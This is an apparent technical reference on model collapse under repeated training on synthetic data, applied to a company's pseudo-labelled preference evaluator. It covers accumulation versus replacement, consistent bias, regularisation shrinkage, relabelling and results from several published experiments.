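The 2024 experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used models that were small even for that time, because each test required training a whole series from scratch. The text experiments used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as TinyStories. A freshly initialised successor then trained either on that dataset alone or on TinyStories plus all the datasets generated so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so "real" data here means only the data that the first model in the series learned from.

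The measure was the average loss on held-out stories, here for predicting the next token (lower is better).

| Model and setting | 1st model | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 4th, replace with a growing set | 10th, replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, one fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
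| Llama 2, about 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

In the first row, the loss under replacement rose from 1.82 to 2.91 by the tenth model, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 16% to about 5%. The control with a growing set is the fairest comparison with accumulation because both use the same number of training tokens. In that control, the loss rose by 0.36 instead of 0.58. More data slowed the increase but didn't stop it, as the linear model would predict.

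At a low temperature, a language model picks its most probable words more often, so its text varies less. The second row shows that replacement did far more damage at the low temperature. Making a generator's samples less random also removes rarer words and phrases from the next training set. After four rounds of accumulation, the loss was almost the same at both temperatures.

Accumulation lowered the loss below that of the first model. The later models also took more training steps, because each made one pass over a larger dataset, so the improvement is not clear evidence that the synthetic stories helped. The researchers' test with a fifth of the data suggests that the extra steps explain much of the lower loss. In that test, one pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56, the fourth accumulated model reached 2.28, and three passes over the real stories alone gave 1.99.

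The researchers trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that proposes three-dimensional shapes for drug-like molecules, on 40,000 examples. Over eight rounds, the loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When new data replaced the old, the loss rose sharply with the first synthetic dataset and hardly changed afterwards, which doesn't match the steady growth in the linear formula.

The image experiment gave the least reassuring result. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Each model generated 163,000 new faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially a single face. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories became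 rare. When the researchers gave real photographs to the last model trained on accumulated data, it reconstructed the glasses and hats, so it could represent these details but seldom generated them.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also cites an earlier image experiment in which quality fell quickly even though the old data was kept. The drop seemed to happen only when each new synthetic batch was twice as large as everything before it. The researchers couldn't explain the discrepancy. The company's first batch of logs is nine times as large as its expert set, though by the second round the new batch is smaller than the existing set.

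### Tests in the settings that first showed collapse

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing and accumulating data in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had demonstrated collapse. This addressed the possible objection that accumulation had succeeded only on tasks its supporters picked.

The simplest is the repeated fitting of a normal distribution, for which Shumailov and colleagues had proved collapse under replacement. Kazdan and colleagues worked out what happens under accumulation. If each round adds T examples, the average fitted variance approaches the original variance times

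$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{T})}{\pi/\sqrt{T}}$$

With ten examples per round, the expected variance levels off at 84% of the original variance, and with 1,000 it levels off at 99.8%. The expected squared error of the mean levels off at the remaining fraction of the original variance. For ten examples this is 0.157, compared with 0.1 for a single fit to real data. As the number of examples per round, T, grows, the ratio between these two errors approaches π²/6, the same constant as in linear regression.

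The second setting is kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. Kazdan and colleagues ran 100 rounds on four standard artificial datasets. The estimates quickly got worse when data was replaced but stayed fairly stable when it accumulated. Some of the estimates from accumulated data were better than the estimate from real data alone, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones.

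However, Kazdan and colleagues also prove that accumulation fails here in the long run if the bumps keep the same width. Each new point is an existing point shifted by a random amount the size of a bump, so the new data are always a little more spread out than the old. If h² is the variance of one bump, 100 rounds of replacement add 100h² to the variance of the data, while accumulation adds h²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 5.2h². In the linear model, the noise from different rounds goes in random directions and largely cancels out, so accumulation weights round i's contribution to the error by 1/i², and these weights have a finite sum. Here every round widens the distribution, so the weights are 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

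The remedy is to make the bumps narrower as the data grow, as statisticians normally do. Kazdan and colleagues show that if the width is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of points, the total spread stays finite when data accumulate. In this case, it stays finite because each new round adds less bias than the one before.

In their third setting, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, an open dataset from Nvidia, using about 12,500 examples per round. At all three sizes, the loss on real test data rose when new data replaced the old and stayed stable when data accumulated. Nvidia released HelpSteer2 for training reward models, but Kazdan and colleagues used it to train models that write answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test evaluators.

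### Training on a sample of the accumulated data

Kazdan and colleagues also tested accumulate-subsample, which keeps the training budget fixed by drawing a random sample of the same size each round. If the company used this method in round 10 and drew 10,000 of the 91,000 examples, the sample would contain about 110 of the 1,000 expert labels on average.

They tried the rule in their three settings and in two new ones, linear regression and language models trained on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was between the losses for replacement and accumulation. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation.

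Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, are more cautious about whether the error levels off. They simulated a simple problem, estimating the centre of a normal distribution by the median, in a million runs of 100 rounds each. The error seemed to plateau, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped growing or was still growing very slowly.

The same algebra applies if the model uses the mean instead of the median. Each round now adds noise from both choosing the sample and generating new data. This noise reaches the next round only through the newest batch, which is 1/n of a pool of n batches, so its contributions to the pool's error shrink with 1/n² and have a finite sum. Each model's error also includes the noise from its own sample. For large batches, the total levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's error, compared with 1.64 times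 for full accumulation. A fixed budget therefore makes the model less accurate, but the error stays bounded.

The company could also weight expert labels differently when it draws its sample, since it knows which labels came from experts. Random sampling treats them like any other example. Dey and Donoho allow for unequal weights in their framework but leave the choice of the best weights to later work.

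### From linear regression to pairwise comparisons

The company's experts compare drafts, so a theorem about numerical grades applies to their comparisons only by analogy. Dey and Donoho prove that the factor n under replacement and the π²/6 bound under accumulation hold for a wide class of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Their result covers comparisons when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, because the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the differences between two drafts' features. This includes the common case of a neural network in which developers retrain only the last layer.

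Their result implies that, under accumulation, a model is always at least as accurate as one trained on 6/π², or about 61%, of the original real data. With 1,000 expert labels and equally large batches of pseudo-labels, the loss in accuracy is at most that from discarding 392 expert labels. Under replacement, the tenth model is only as accurate as one trained on 100 expert labels, and the hundredth as one trained on 10.

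The proof works because a model trained on many examples is only slightly wrong. Its labels are so similar to real ones that a statistician can analyse the mixture as if it were all real and correct for the small shift each round adds.

Dey and Donoho also tested classifiers, which are closer to evaluators than the text and image generators in the other experiments. They fitted logistic regressions for 50 rounds on four small public datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on Titanic passengers. Test loss barely increased under accumulation but rose considerably under replacement. They then classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, using features from four pretrained networks. The loss rose under both rules, though more slowly under accumulation. They stopped training early to save computing time, so these classifiers don't exactly match the ones in the theorem.

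The assumptions behind the bound are stricter than they look:

- Each pseudo-label is a random draw from the model's own predicted probabilities.
- The inputs come from the same known distribution in every round, although Dey and Donoho say the proof can be adapted if the distribution changes.
- With unlimited real data, training would arrive at the true weights.
- The number of examples per round goes to infinity while the number of rounds stays fixed.

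The company's loop violates the first assumption in two ways, because its pseudo-labels aren't random draws and its confidence filter removes low-confidence cases. The π²/6 bound therefore doesn't apply to the company's evaluator, even if the evaluator's score is a weighted sum of features.

### When accumulation fails

The last assumption on the list, a fixed number of rounds, also fixes the share of real data at one over that number. Barzilai and Shamir point out that a result of this kind can't show what happens as the number of rounds grows and that share goes to zero.

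They settle the question for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the model that makes the training data most probable. Under accumulation, with n examples per round, they show that the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones stays below a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of parameters. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only for how large n must be, and the required n grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is very slow. The core of the proof is again that round t moves the parameters by a random step with weight 1/t, and that the squares of these weights have a finite sum.

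The theorem requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the model's predictions. Barzilai and Shamir show that accumulation can fail quickly without it. In their first counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models can also put a little weight on the interval from 2 to 3, part of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as the weight increases.

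With 1,000 real examples, the first model's distribution almost always differs from the true one by less than 0.7%. But it puts a tiny weight, on the order of 1/n, on the stretch from 2 to 3. It then generates n new examples, so there is a fixed chance that at least one of them falls there, however large n is. If one does, maximum likelihood places the second model's spike on top of it, because that makes this one example enormously probable. The second model is then far from the truth, although every real example is still in its training set. In another construction, which doesn't depend on the sample size, the failure comes later, but the number of rounds before it can grow arbitrarily slowly with n.

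Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and doubt that accumulation would fail like this with smooth models. They also think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. A reward model's scores usually change smoothly with its parameters, but the pseudo-labels can change abruptly, because a score gap that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 turns "A is better" into "B is better". The theorem therefore doesn't cover the company's evaluator, though this doesn't prove that the evaluator would collapse.

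Accumulation isn't always the better rule, even when it is safe. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) studies models that estimate the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, with some fresh real data mixed into their training. Accumulation improved the estimates when every round had the same number of synthetic examples, but not reliably when the batches grew. If the share of real data in round t fell in proportion to 1/t, the accumulated estimates failed to converge on the true probabilities, even with batches that grew as fast as t³. A likely reason is that accumulation keeps the outputs of the early, less accurate models in the training set after better data have become available. *From Collapse to Improvement* also finds that the estimates only get worse over the rounds without any fresh real data.

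## Whether accumulation protects an evaluator with a consistent bias

The linear-regression theorem shows that accumulation limits the error under three premises, all of which a real evaluator can break. The errors in the pseudo-labels must average to zero, the evaluator must draw its pseudo-labels at random from its own predictions instead of always giving its best guess, and a pseudo-label must stay the same once assigned. The company therefore can't conclude from these results alone that keeping all its data will keep its evaluator close to the experts, no matter how many logs it labels.

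### How a consistent bias grows

A consistent bias is an error that pushes the pseudo-labels in the same direction every round. Suppose the experts grade single drafts from 0 to 10, and each evaluator, when labeling the logs, grades apologetic drafts b points higher than its own training labels would justify. Suppose also that the company starts with as many expert labels as it adds logs per round, and that every batch contains the same mix of drafts.

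Under replacement, each evaluator learns its predecessor's error and adds a further bias of b, so the error after t rounds is t × b.

Under accumulation, the training set at the start of round t consists of t equal batches. Their average error is eₜ₋₁, the error of the evaluator that trained on them. The new batch has an error of eₜ₋₁ + b and makes up 1/(t + 1) of the enlarged set, so

$$e_t = \frac{t\,e_{t-1} + (e_{t-1} + b)}{t+1} = e_{t-1} + \frac{b}{t+1}$$

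$$e_t = b\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t+1}\right)$$

This sum grows without limit, though slowly. The calculation is this reference's own and not a published theorem, but it uses the same weights of 1/i as the regression result. The weights themselves add up here because a consistent bias never cancels, whereas the regression result adds up their squares because independent noise partly cancels. The last column of the table gives the typical size of the error if each round adds a random error of size b instead.

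| Rounds | Consistent bias, replace | Consistent bias, accumulate | Random error, accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | 0.5b | 0.5b |
| 10 | 10b | 2.0b | 0.75b |
| 100 | 100b | 4.2b | 0.80b |

Accumulation still slows the error greatly, taking more than 33,000 rounds to reach the level that replacement reaches in ten. But even a small error can change a verdict. Suppose the experts give the direct draft a 7 and the apologetic draft a 6.5, and b is 0.2. The evaluator then ranks the apologetic draft first from round 3 under replacement and from round 18 under accumulation. With the company's actual numbers, 1,000 expert labels and 9,000 logs per round, accumulation delays this change only until round 8, because the first batches of logs carry more weight.

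Accumulation slows the growth of the error only because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last. If the policy produces more logs each round, so that every batch is as large as all the earlier data combined, each round adds b/2 to the error, which again grows linearly.

A fixed score range would cap the error. A grade can't exceed 10, so the apologetic draft's grade can be at most 3.5 points too high. In pairwise comparisons, the error would reach its limit when the evaluator always preferred the apologetic draft. The evaluator would then be wrong on every pair in which the experts prefer the direct draft.

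Barzilai and Shamir make the same distinction in their proof, splitting the model's movement into two parts. The first averages to zero and stays bounded. The second need not average to zero, and their bound on it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This growth does no harm in their setting because the second part also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples per round. An evaluator's bias toward apologies, however, doesn't shrink when the company collects more logs.

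*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* gives an example of consistent bias under replacement. Each model estimates the mean of a normal distribution from its predecessor's n examples, then adds 1/√n, always in the same direction, so the bias shrinks as batches grow. If batch size grows like t^1.5 over generations t, an unbiased estimate stays near the truth, but the biased one drifts away with a probability that approaches one. Batch size must grow faster than t² to prevent this. If larger batches don't reduce the bias at all, no rate of growth prevents the drift.

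*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* doesn't claim to cover an evaluator with a consistent bias. Its discussion lists the amplification of a model's artefacts as separate from unbounded test error, and leaves open what causes each.

### Where a consistent bias could come from

An evaluator's bias can persist through retraining without growing. If the first evaluator overrates apologies by 0.2 points and every successor copies it exactly, the error stays at 0.2 under both rules. The sums above include only the error added in each round, not this initial bias.

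Length is the best-documented bias in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human labelers tend to choose longer responses, that reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality, and that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight length skew in the data. So part of the bias is already in the human labels, and training the policy makes it more visible in the logs. People also reward responses that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can redirect the policy towards another. It cites two length corrections that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people do want the longer response.

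Reward models can also be biased toward smaller features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes a method to remove their preferences for long responses, many paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks.

The direction of the bias varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where short and long answers can be equally correct. An older model based on DeBERTa rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalised it. This is only partly reassuring for the company, because it restarts from the same base model in every round, and any preference that model has may well point the same way each time.

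The evidence that models prefer their own style is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how far language models favour their own answers, using three other models as the standard, and found that the response's style and the judge's post-training data both affect the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, to separate this preference from style and quality. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's raised or lowered its score accordingly, whether or not the label was true. The company's evaluator sees no such labels. And because the same policy writes both drafts, a general liking for that policy's prose raises both scores equally, so only a preference for something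 that differs between the drafts can distort the verdict.

The confidence filter can turn a mild preference into a strong one. In a log of 100 pairs, each with one apologetic and one direct draft, the evaluator might give the apologetic draft an 85% chance of being better in 30 pairs and a 30% chance in the other 70. The average is 46.5%. A filter set at 0.8 keeps only the first 30 pairs, and their pseudo-labels all favour the apologetic draft. An evaluator trained on these pairs will learn to always favour apologies. This can happen even if every pseudo-label is correct, because the filter has removed all the pairs in which the direct draft was favoured.

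There is little direct evidence on confidence filters in repeated training. The closest is *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026), which studies how developers select synthetic data for generators. It proves that selection based on a small and unrepresentative sample of real data speeds up collapse and reduces the variety of outputs. The company's filter relies on an evaluator that began with 1,000 labelled pairs, so the same concern applies, although the proof does not cover this case. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a different kind of selection, in which a screening step drops input variables before the final model trains. It examines whether model-made labels can cause that step to drop variables that matter.

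To estimate b, the company would have to compare successive evaluators on the same drafts. It could also look for pairs in which a suspected bias would favor one draft but the experts chose the other. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test of this kind from a public collection of human votes. It keeps pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people chose the shorter one. The company could build a similar test from pairs in which its staff rejected the apologetic draft. If each new evaluator gets more of these pairs wrong, the bias is growing.

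### Pseudo-labels without random noise

The company's pseudo-labels contain no random draw. This was harmless in the linear model only because nothing else influenced the weights. But most developers regularise their models, penalising large weights to prevent overfitting.

The effect is easiest to see with one feature. Let S be the sum of its squared values over all drafts and λ the strength of the penalty. A model that trains on its predecessor's predictions gets the weight

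$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{S}{S+\lambda}\; w_{\text{old}}$$

If λ is zero, nothing changes. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) gives the general formula for many features and for any mixture of true labels and predictions on the same inputs, and there too a penalty of zero returns the original weights. (Self-distillation is the usual name for training a model on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture.)

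With a positive λ, the weight shrinks in every round, fastest for rare features. Suppose λ is 10 and the company's drafts have three features that never occur together: an apology in 500 drafts, a refund deadline in 90 and a note on legal rights in 10. Each refit then keeps 98% of the apology's weight, 90% of the deadline's and 50% of the note's. After ten refits, the apology has 82% of its original weight, the deadline 35% and the note 0.1%, so the note has practically no effect on the evaluator's scores.

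Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved a general version of this for nonlinear functions. In their set-up, training picks the simplest function whose mean squared error on the labels stays within a tolerance ε. Each refit shrinks the predictions, which become the next labels. Eventually the labels are so small that a function which is zero everywhere is within the tolerance, and training picks that. The number of refits before this happens is at least

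$$\frac{r-1}{\kappa}$$

where r is the typical size of the original labels divided by √ε, and κ measures how unevenly the data support the components from which the model builds its function. Until then, the model uses fewer and fewer of these components.

A few rounds of refitting can help, because the components that disappear first often contain mostly noise. In an example with eleven noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after the third refit. Mobahi and colleagues also trained ResNet and VGG image classifiers through chains of more than ten refits. Accuracy on new images rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined.

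Later work confirms that self-distillation can help. Das and Sanghavi (2023) found in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that when many labels are wrong, the best training objective can give the model's own predictions a weight above 1, so the noisy labels get a negative weight. This worked on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) cites a result that, for data with a few dominant patterns, the best number of refits equals the number of patterns if the developer adjusts the penalty each time. So if the company's experts often contradict each other, a round or two of pseudo-labelling could improve its evaluator, but these results don't support repeating it indefinitely.

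Mixing true labels into every refit limits the shrinkage. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves that infinitely many such refits amount to one ordinary fit with a stronger penalty. In the one-feature case, a 10% weight on the true labels makes the penalty ten times as strong. The refund deadline would settle at 47% of its true weight, compared with 90% after a single fit. However, the paper's true labels and predictions belong to the same inputs, whereas the company's experts never saw the drafts in the logs.

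The shrinkage occurs when a model passes on its exact scores. The company's evaluator passes on only pairwise verdicts about which draft is better, so a score gap of 0.1 produces the same verdict as a gap of 3. This stops the scores from fading to zero, but the evaluator's preference for minor qualities can still be lost. If a note on legal rights adds so little to a draft's score that it never decides a comparison, the verdicts don't reflect it, and the next evaluator can't learn its value from the logs.

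### What relabelling does to the old logs

The theorem for accumulation assumes that each batch of labels is final, but a developer has good reasons to relabel old batches. If the evaluator has improved, its old pseudo-labels contain mistakes that the new version wouldn't make, and relabelling takes only computing time.

With a consistent bias, relabelling removes most of the protection. Start again with equal batches, keep the expert labels as they are, and let the newest evaluator relabel every log in every round. In round t, the expert labels make up 1/(t + 1) of the set and have no error. All the other labels now have the newest evaluator's error plus b:

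$$e_t = \frac{t}{t+1}\,(e_{t-1} + b) = \frac{t\,b}{2}$$

The error grows linearly, half as fast as under replacement. With nine logs per expert label in each batch, as in the company's case, it grows 90% as fast as under replacement. The old pseudo-labels protected the evaluator because they came from earlier, less biased evaluators, and relabelling overwrites them.

The table compares the rules after ten rounds with equal batches, again using this reference's own calculations. The random noise column gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first evaluator's. The last column gives the share of a feature's true weight that remains if the labels have no noise and the penalty grows with the data, so that each fit keeps 90% of the weight in its training labels.

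| Rule | Consistent bias | Random noise | Weight left under regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace | 10b | 11 | 31% |
| Accumulate and keep the old pseudo-labels | 2.0b | 1.56 | 73% |
| Accumulate and relabel all logs | 5b | 1.45 | 56% |

Relabelling does slightly better than keeping the old labels on random noise, because every round draws new noise for all the logs and averages it over a larger number of them. It does clearly worse on the other two measures. A company that trusted the regression theorem would therefore see no harm in relabelling, and would lose much of its protection against the errors the theorem leaves out.

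The arithmetic also assumes that each evaluator is no better than the last. If a new base model or more expert labels have made the evaluator more accurate, keeping the old pseudo-labels preserves old mistakes. Before relabelling anything, the company can check whether the new evaluator is more accurate by testing both on expert-labelled pairs outside the training set. Measuring agreement with the old pseudo-labels can't show this, because a disagreement could be an improvement or a new error.

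### An evaluator that improved without human preference labels

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict this. The experiment started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and retrained it as a judge over five iterations without any human preference labels. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test in which an evaluator picks the better of two responses, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, or 88.7% by majority vote over 32 attempts. The same kind of judge scored 85.6% after one round of training on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 human annotations, and 87.0% after further rounds.

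The improvement was uneven:

| Model | RewardBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on HelpSteer2's human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 75.4% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| Iteration 1 | 83.9% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Iteration 2 | 86.0% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Iteration 3 | 87.5% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| Iteration 4 | 87.7% | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Iteration 5 | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.0% |

About two thirds of the gain on RewardBench came in the first iteration, for which another model, Mixtral, wrote the judgements. The first iteration still reached 81.4% when Llama judged its own responses instead, so the gain didn't depend entirely on Mixtral. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts, barely changed. On HelpSteer2 the gain was 5.5 points, and most of it came early. Within RewardBench, the scores for safety and difficult chat questions rose by more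 than 20 points. The reasoning score peaked at 83.9% in the third iteration and then fell to 81.0%, although all the training prompts were reasoning questions.

The evaluator could improve because the labels came from how the responses were written, not from its own judgments. For each of 20,582 questions from real users, Mixtral wrote a normal answer. It then wrote a similar but different question and a good answer to that one. The second answer addresses the wrong question, so the method labels it the worse response to the original. The evaluator compared the two answers up to 15 times and explained its reasoning each time. Wang and colleagues kept one explanation whose verdict matched the label, and discarded the pair if no verdict matched. They then trained the original Llama model on the explanations they kept.

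The label comes from how Mixtral built the pair, so if the evaluator wrongly picks the second answer because it is longer, that verdict doesn't enter the training set. The evaluator's bias can affect which pairs are kept and how the explanations read, but it can't reverse a label or add b to the verdicts round after round. The rule for keeping data had little to do with the method's success, because the method generates new judgements in every iteration and restarts from the same model.

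The score depended on how the bad answers were constructed. When Wang and colleagues simply asked for a bad answer, the score after one iteration was 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for their usual method. They also acknowledge that the starting model must already be fairly well aligned with human preferences. Their starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had been through instruction tuning, so human judgement had already entered the process at that stage.

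Constructed pairs can also have a consistent bias. If the wrong answers were usually shorter, for example, the evaluator would learn to prefer longer ones. But the size of that bias depends on how the developer builds the pairs, and a biased evaluator doesn't increase it in the next round. After five iterations, the evaluator still preferred the second position, although its training data had equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better". It scored 91.1% on RewardBench when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first.

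The company could use the same method for some of its mistakes. For a customer with a cancelled booking, it could pair a correct reply with a good reply about a delayed booking, and it would know which is better without asking anyone. It can't build such a pair for apologies, because whether that customer should read an apology before the refund is a matter of judgement. For such questions, the evaluator still depends on the company's 1,000 expert labels.

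## Keeping a frozen expert-labelled set while the logs are replaced

If the company accumulates logs, its expert labels fall to 1.1% of the training set by round 10. It can prevent this by keeping the labels as a frozen set and replacing the old logs with the newest ones.

Several research systems follow this rule or something close to it, and most of their results are good. But in one experiment, adding pseudo-labels made the evaluator worse even though the labelled pairs kept 70% of the training weight.

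### Three rounds with Llama and Gemma

He et al. start every round with a clean copy of the labelled set and add the pairs from their fixed pool that the latest model labels with at least 80% confidence. They keep a pseudo-label from an earlier round only if the latest model would also assign it.

The data came from eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 labelled pairs in total. He and colleagues hid most of the labels, keeping a sixteenth (43,750) for Meta's Llama3-8B and a quarter (175,000) for Google's smaller Gemma-2B. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50%.

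| Evaluator | Llama3-8B | Pseudo-labels in Llama's training set | Gemma-2B | Pseudo-labels in Gemma's training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 52.0% | none | 48.3% | none |
| Labelled pairs only | 68.8% | none | 52.4% | none |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 54.0% | 55.3% | 43.5% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 85.0% | 62.2% | 56.9% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 87.6% | 62.5% | 56.5% |
| All labels | 86.2% | none | 65.8% | none |

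With Llama, three rounds of pseudo-labelling closed 88% of the performance gap between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. He and colleagues also trained Llama on a quarter of the labels without pseudo-labels, and it reached 83.7%. The pseudo-labels therefore helped slightly more than 131,250 additional labels did. Collecting that many labels would take about 4,800 hours at Airbnb's average of 2.2 minutes per comparison.

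The company shouldn't expect the same from 1,000 labels. He and colleagues warn that a first evaluator trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and pass on its errors. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* tests their method by training a Mistral-7B policy with only 611 labelled pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo judges a policy's answers, the policy's win rate was 14.9% after correcting for answer length. Training the policy directly on the 611 pairs, without pseudo-labels, gave 17.0%. This is weak evidence because the paper proposes a competing method and the test measures the policy instead of the evaluator.

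In the company's case, the frozen set makes up 10% of the data in every round. For Llama, the share of labelled pairs fell from 46% in round 1 to 12% in round 3, although neither the labelled set nor the pool had changed. The model became more confident, so the number of pairs that passed the filter rose from about 51,000 in round 1 to 308,000 in round 3. To keep the share of expert labels fixed as well as their number, a developer has to cap the number of pseudo-labels or give the two groups fixed weights.

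Gemma hardly improved after round 2, and the number of pairs that passed its filter also stopped growing. He et al. think the model had reached its learning capacity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 3.2 points higher when trained on all the true labels.

Gemma also did badly on Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of difficult chat questions. It scored 50.0% before any preference training, then fell below the 50% expected from guessing, with 36.0% after training on the labelled pairs and 35.7% after round 3. The pseudo-labels don't explain the low score, because training on all the true labels gave only 37.5%. He and colleagues explain that longer responses tend to win in the ordinary chat category and simpler ones in Chat Hard, and that a small model struggles to learn both. If so, Gemma learned the mistake from the labelled pairs, and reusing them in every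 round could only preserve it. Llama's Chat Hard score also fell at first, from 53.3% to 40.8%, but recovered to 59.2% by round 3.

None of these results isolates the effect of keeping the labelled pairs, because He and colleagues never removed them from Llama's or Gemma's training set after the first round. The closest test is their run with PairRM, a small existing reward model that they retrained only on its own confident labels, with no frozen set. Its average score rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in three rounds. Most of the gain was in safety, where the score rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, while Chat Hard fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. A model that gets most safety comparisons wrong seems unlikely to learn the right answers from its own labels on them, so the safety gain probably came from training on other kinds of pairs.

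### How PerSPL labels single responses

Xu and colleagues keep the labelled pairs too, but their logs are single responses with no second response to compare. The reward model, which learns a separate preference for each user, has to judge from the score alone whether that user would like a response. Their method, PerSPL, repeats four steps:

1. The reward model trains. In the first round it uses only the labelled pairs.
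2. A calibration curve for each user converts scores into probabilities. To fit it, the method marks every preferred response in the user's labelled pairs as 1 and every rejected one as 0, then finds the best curve that never falls as the score rises.
3. The curve labels the logs. With a threshold of 0.8, a response with a probability above 0.8 counts as good and one below 0.2 as bad. The rest drop out. The thresholds ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the dataset.
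4. The new pseudo-labels replace all the old ones, the reward model goes back to random weights, and the next round begins.

Pseudo-labels never enter the calibration. They can distort the curve only indirectly, by changing the scores that the model gives to the labelled responses.

From the second round on, the training loss is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{pseudo}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{centre}}$$

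The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs, and the second is the loss on the pseudo-labelled responses. The third, a small correction to the scores, was essential. Xu and colleagues set α between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives the labelled pairs most of the weight. On most of the datasets, each training step uses four labelled pairs and up to 16 pseudo-labelled responses per user, so weighting every example equally would give the labelled pairs only about 20% of the weight.

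### Pseudo-labels that did harm although the labels stayed

The correction handles the two prompts from the first section. Responses to the first prompt score 101 and 100, and responses to the second score 1 and 0. Any threshold between 1 and 100 labels both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad, so half of the pseudo-labels are wrong. More labelled pairs of the same kind may not help, because the score gap between the two responses to each prompt is already correct.

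Score centring penalises the squared average of the two scores in each labelled pair:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one. Perfect centring would change each pair's scores to 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would then label all four responses correctly.

Xu and colleagues trained the model with and without centring, and with and without pseudo-labels. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from users included in training from the start. The Reddit users are real people who compared summaries. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, each with a different weighting of five human ratings such as correctness and verbosity.

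| Test | Labelled pairs only | With centring | With pseudo-labels | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, similar users | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

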